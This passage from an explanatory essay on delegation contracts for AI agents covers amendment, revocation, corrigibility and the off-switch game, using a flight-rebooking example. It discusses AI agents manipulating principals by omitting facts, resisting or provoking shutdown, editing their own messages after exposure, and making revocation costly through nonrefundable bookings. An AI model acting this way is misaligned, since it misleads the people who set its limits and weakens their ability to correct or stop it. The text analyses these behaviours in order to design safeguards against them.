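These costs are lower for an intent contract because the principal can change it without bargaining with the agent. However, an enforcement point has no discretion. A manager can excuse an employee who spent 205 under a cap of 200, but an enforcement point refuses the purchase, and the traveller may lose the seat. The principal therefore needs a quick way to grant an exception.

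*The Law and Legality of Smart Contracts* (2017) distinguishes strong smart contracts from weak ones by how hard they are to revoke or modify. An intent contract should be hard for the agent to revoke or modify but easy for the principal.

### Who may change what

The principal may amend any term or revoke the whole contract. The agent may only narrow its own authority. For example, an agent could give up its permission to send email before it opens web pages written by strangers. If one of those pages then hijacks the agent, the agent cannot send email.

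This protection works only if restoring the permission needs the principal's approval, as any widening of the rules does in Progent. The contract should also prevent the agent from giving up certain permissions, as well as duties such as keeping logs. For example, an agent that gave up the permission to release a fare hold could leave the traveller with a reservation that nobody wants.

#### When a change only narrows

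An enforcement point that accepts narrowing from the agent needs a way to recognise it. Armesto and Kolb provide one with the result that applied earlier to the corrected fare cap. If the set of possible actions stays the same and the new version of each test (task σ, evidence ε, method π, authority ι) implies the old one, the delegation envelope D can only shrink:

(σ′ ⇒ σ) ∧ (ε′ ⇒ ε) ∧ (π′ ⇒ π) ∧ (ι′ ⇒ ι) ⇒ D′ ⊆ D

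The proof is that any action in the new envelope D′ passes all four new tests, so it also passes all four old ones and was already in D.

All four implications matter. Suppose an agent proposes to lower the fare cap from 200 to 150 and to replace "same cabin" with "same cabin or higher". The new contract would permit a business-class seat that costs 120 more, which the old contract prohibited, so the enforcement point should treat the proposal as a widening even though it lowers the cap.

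Armesto and Kolb exclude revisions that add actions, roles or tools. Suppose the principal lowers the cap to 150 and gives the agent a tool for reserving train seats. If the tests cover only price, destination and arrival time, then even though every test is at least as strict as before, the agent may now reserve a train seat for an additional 120, which it could not do without the tool.

They also exclude revisions that split one action into several. A contract might forbid "book a ticket" as a single action. If the software later offers "hold a fare" and "pay for a held fare" instead, a rule written for bookings may not cover the payment. To be safe, the enforcement point would therefore refuse new kinds of action until the principal approves them.

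The agent's authority can also grow without any change to the contract's text. The sample rebooking contract refers to the current travel policy, so an employee who loosens the policy also loosens the contract. If the agent can edit the policy, it can expand its own authority. The drafter can avoid this by citing a specific version of the policy or by restricting edits to the policy as tightly as edits to the contract.

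A stricter term can also conflict with what the agent has already done. If a principal cuts a budget from 2,000 to 1,000 after the agent has committed 1,400, the agent cannot comply just by stopping further spending. The amendment should state whether it only stops further spending or also requires the agent to cancel some bookings.

### Revoking a contract halfway through an action

An expiry date ends the agent's authority even if the principal has forgotten about the contract. Revocation ends it sooner, but either can take effect partway through a job. Suppose a wider version of the rebooking contract lets the agent buy tickets and cancel old ones.

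| What the agent has done | What should happen after revocation |
|---|---|
| Searched for flights | The enforcement point refuses any further action |
| Placed a hold | A program releases the hold |
| Sent a purchase request and received no answer | A program asks the airline whether the purchase went through |
| Cancelled the old ticket but not bought a new one | A person decides immediately how the traveller will get there |
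| Bought a nonrefundable ticket | The principal learns of the cost and decides whether to keep the ticket |

Armesto and Kolb propose measuring how many reversible actions a system can undo within a stated time. But if revocation removes every permission at once, nothing can release the hold. The contract should therefore specify that revocation ends the authority to start new work but leaves a small set of permissions for winding up existing work. If the principal revoked the contract because the agent behaved suspiciously, a conventional program should wind up the work, as the control routine does in Ciliberto and colleagues' design.

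The drafter can also make revocation less harmful by choosing the order of the steps. If an agent books the new seat before it cancels the old one, the traveller always has a ticket, though they may briefly have two.

Revocation also takes time to reach the enforcement point. With checks every five seconds, as in Haberkamp's draft, an agent that makes ten payments of up to 20 each per second could spend up to 1,000 after the principal revokes the contract. If that is too much, the principal can require a check before every payment or slow the payments down.

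### Amendments the agent asks for

The agent is often the first to discover that a term is wrong. If the only flight that arrives in time costs 230 more, the agent should be able to ask for a higher cap. But the principal may then decide based on what the agent chose to report. An agent that omits a cheaper flight from a neighbouring airport can make the higher cap look necessary without stating anything false.

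Several small requests can also add up to an amendment that the principal would have refused. For example, five increases of 20 raise a cap of 200 to 300. The approval screen should therefore compare the proposed cap with both the original and the current one.

An exception for one action is usually the safest response to an unusual case. The principal can approve this 230 increase for this traveller's flight and leave the cap at 200. The next expensive flight requires a new decision, and a mistaken approval affects only one trip.

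A waiting period before a lasting change gives the principal time to reconsider, or someone else time to object. Buterin describes a similar proposal for MakerDAO, another Ethereum project, to delay any rule change so that members who disliked it could sell their tokens first. Waiting doesn't work for a flight that leaves in two hours, but a company that wants to raise its general cap can usually wait a day. Revocations and stricter limits should take effect immediately.

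The program that prepares an approval screen can get flight prices directly from the airline and show them beside the agent's explanation. This would reveal the cheaper flight if the program also searched neighbouring airports, but it would not help a principal who approves every request without reading it.

### The off-switch game

An agent that omits the cheaper flight may be careless, or it may be pursuing its goal by influencing the person who sets its limits. *Corrigibility* (Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues, 2015) calls a system corrigible if it cooperates when its creators try to correct it or shut it down, and asks how to design one. A system with almost any goal has a reason not to cooperate, because it will usually achieve less of that goal if someone switches it off or gives it a different one.

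*The Off-Switch Game* shows how uncertainty can give a system a reason to accept correction. Suppose a robot's objective is to do what is best for a person, but it is unsure whether an action is worth +10 to them (probability 0.6) or −20 (probability 0.4). It can act, switch itself off, or defer by proposing the action and letting the person decide.

| Choice | Average contribution if the action is good | Average contribution if it is bad | Expected value |
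|---|---|---|---|
| Act | 0.6 × 10 = 6 | 0.4 × −20 = −8 | −2 |
| Switch off | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Defer to a person who always knows which it is | 6 | 0 | 6 |
| Defer to a person who errs one time in five | 0.8 × 6 = 4.8 | 0.2 × −8 = −1.6 | 3.2 |

Deferring is the best choice even if the person makes some mistakes. If the person errs with probability e, whether the action is good or bad, deferring is worth 6 − 14e, which is better than switching off as long as e is below about 43%.

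People who approve too readily can do worse than this. Anthropic's testers refused only 13.6% of dangerous commands. If a person approved every good action but refused only that share of the bad ones, deferring would be worth about −0.9, and the robot would do better to switch itself off. If the robot's description of the action persuaded the person to approve everything, deferring would be worth −2, the same as acting without asking. An agent that influences its principal can therefore remove the benefit of deferring while still appearing to defer.

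#### What certainty does

Now suppose the robot is certain that the action is worth +10. It expects 10 whether it acts or defers to a person who never errs, so it gains nothing by deferring. If the person errs one time in five, it expects only 8 from deferring and has a reason to act without permission.

The robot can prefer acting to deferring without being completely certain. If p is its probability that the action is good, acting is worth 30p − 20, and deferring to the person who errs one time in five is worth 12p − 4. Acting looks better once p exceeds 8/9, or about 89%. The robot's estimate may also be wrong. If the true probability is 0.6, a robot that is certain the action is good will act and average −2, when deferring would have averaged 3.2.

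A fixed goal term can create this kind of certainty. Suppose the contract's goal is for the traveller to arrive before the meeting, and the agent treats this as everything the traveller wants. The traveller then decides to join by video and tries to revoke the contract. To the agent, revocation can only reduce the chance of arriving on time. It sees nothing to gain by deferring because it assumes the traveller has no relevant information to add.

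Language models do not usually choose actions by calculating expected values like these. The example shows an incentive to resist, but we cannot use it to predict how often a particular agent will do so. A drafter still has a reason to state that the goal applies only while the contract is in force, and that the principal may have reasons for ending it that the contract does not mention.

Such wording may not be enough for an agent that pursues its objective very effectively. Soares and colleagues examine ways to give a system one objective for normal operation and another that applies once someone presses a shutdown button. The system has a reason to prevent anyone from pressing the button if it expects to score less after shutdown, and a reason to get someone to press it, perhaps by behaving alarmingly, if it expects to score more. A designer can try to balance the two scores, but then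 the system may have no reason to keep the button working or to build one into other systems it creates. Soares and colleagues found no proposal that met all their requirements.

### Revocation without the agent's consent

A security engineer could reply that the agent's agreement doesn't matter if the enforcement point controls every tool. When the principal revokes the contract, the enforcement point stops passing the agent's requests. In the off-switch game, this removes the robot's option of acting without permission. If Summer Yue had been able to withdraw her agent's access to the email tool from her phone, the deletions would have stopped however the model interpreted her messages.

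The reply is correct for actions that pass through the enforcement point, but it depends on several conditions:

- The agent is isolated, so it has no other way to act.
- The agent cannot alter the record of revocations or keep the signal from arriving. If the enforcement point cannot check the record, it refuses the request.
- The principal finds out about the problem from sources the agent does not control.
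- Revocation takes effect before the agent can do unacceptable harm.
- Revocation also stops the agent's sub-agents, scheduled jobs and any other programs it has started.
- Someone or something can safely finish or undo the work that remains.

The third condition is hard to guarantee because principals often rely on the agent's own reports. During the AI Security Institute's hacking challenge, an agent edited its earlier messages after someone exposed what it was doing. An agent could avoid revocation without attacking the enforcement point if it could keep the principal satisfied. Keeping logs that the agent cannot edit helps if someone reads them.

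An agent can also make revocation expensive while staying within its contract. For example, if an agent allowed to book hotels can choose between refundable and nonrefundable rooms and books the nonrefundable ones first, the principal loses more by ending the contract and may let the agent continue for that reason. A term requiring refundable bookings until the plans are final would limit this.

Enforcement also cannot supply the help a corrigible system would give. Soares and colleagues want such a system to avoid deceiving its operators and to repair any broken safety measures, or at least warn someone about them. An enforcement point can block a suspect agent's next payment, but it cannot make the agent explain which earlier payments were mistakes, so the principal would have to work that out from the records.

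Of the six conditions, the drafter has the most control over how much harm the agent can do before revocation takes effect. An agent allowed to send $50 million in one transfer can lose all of it before anyone has a reason to intervene. If the contract instead requires the bank to hold large transfers for a day, the principal has that day to notice a mistake and cancel, provided the bank notifies them directly.
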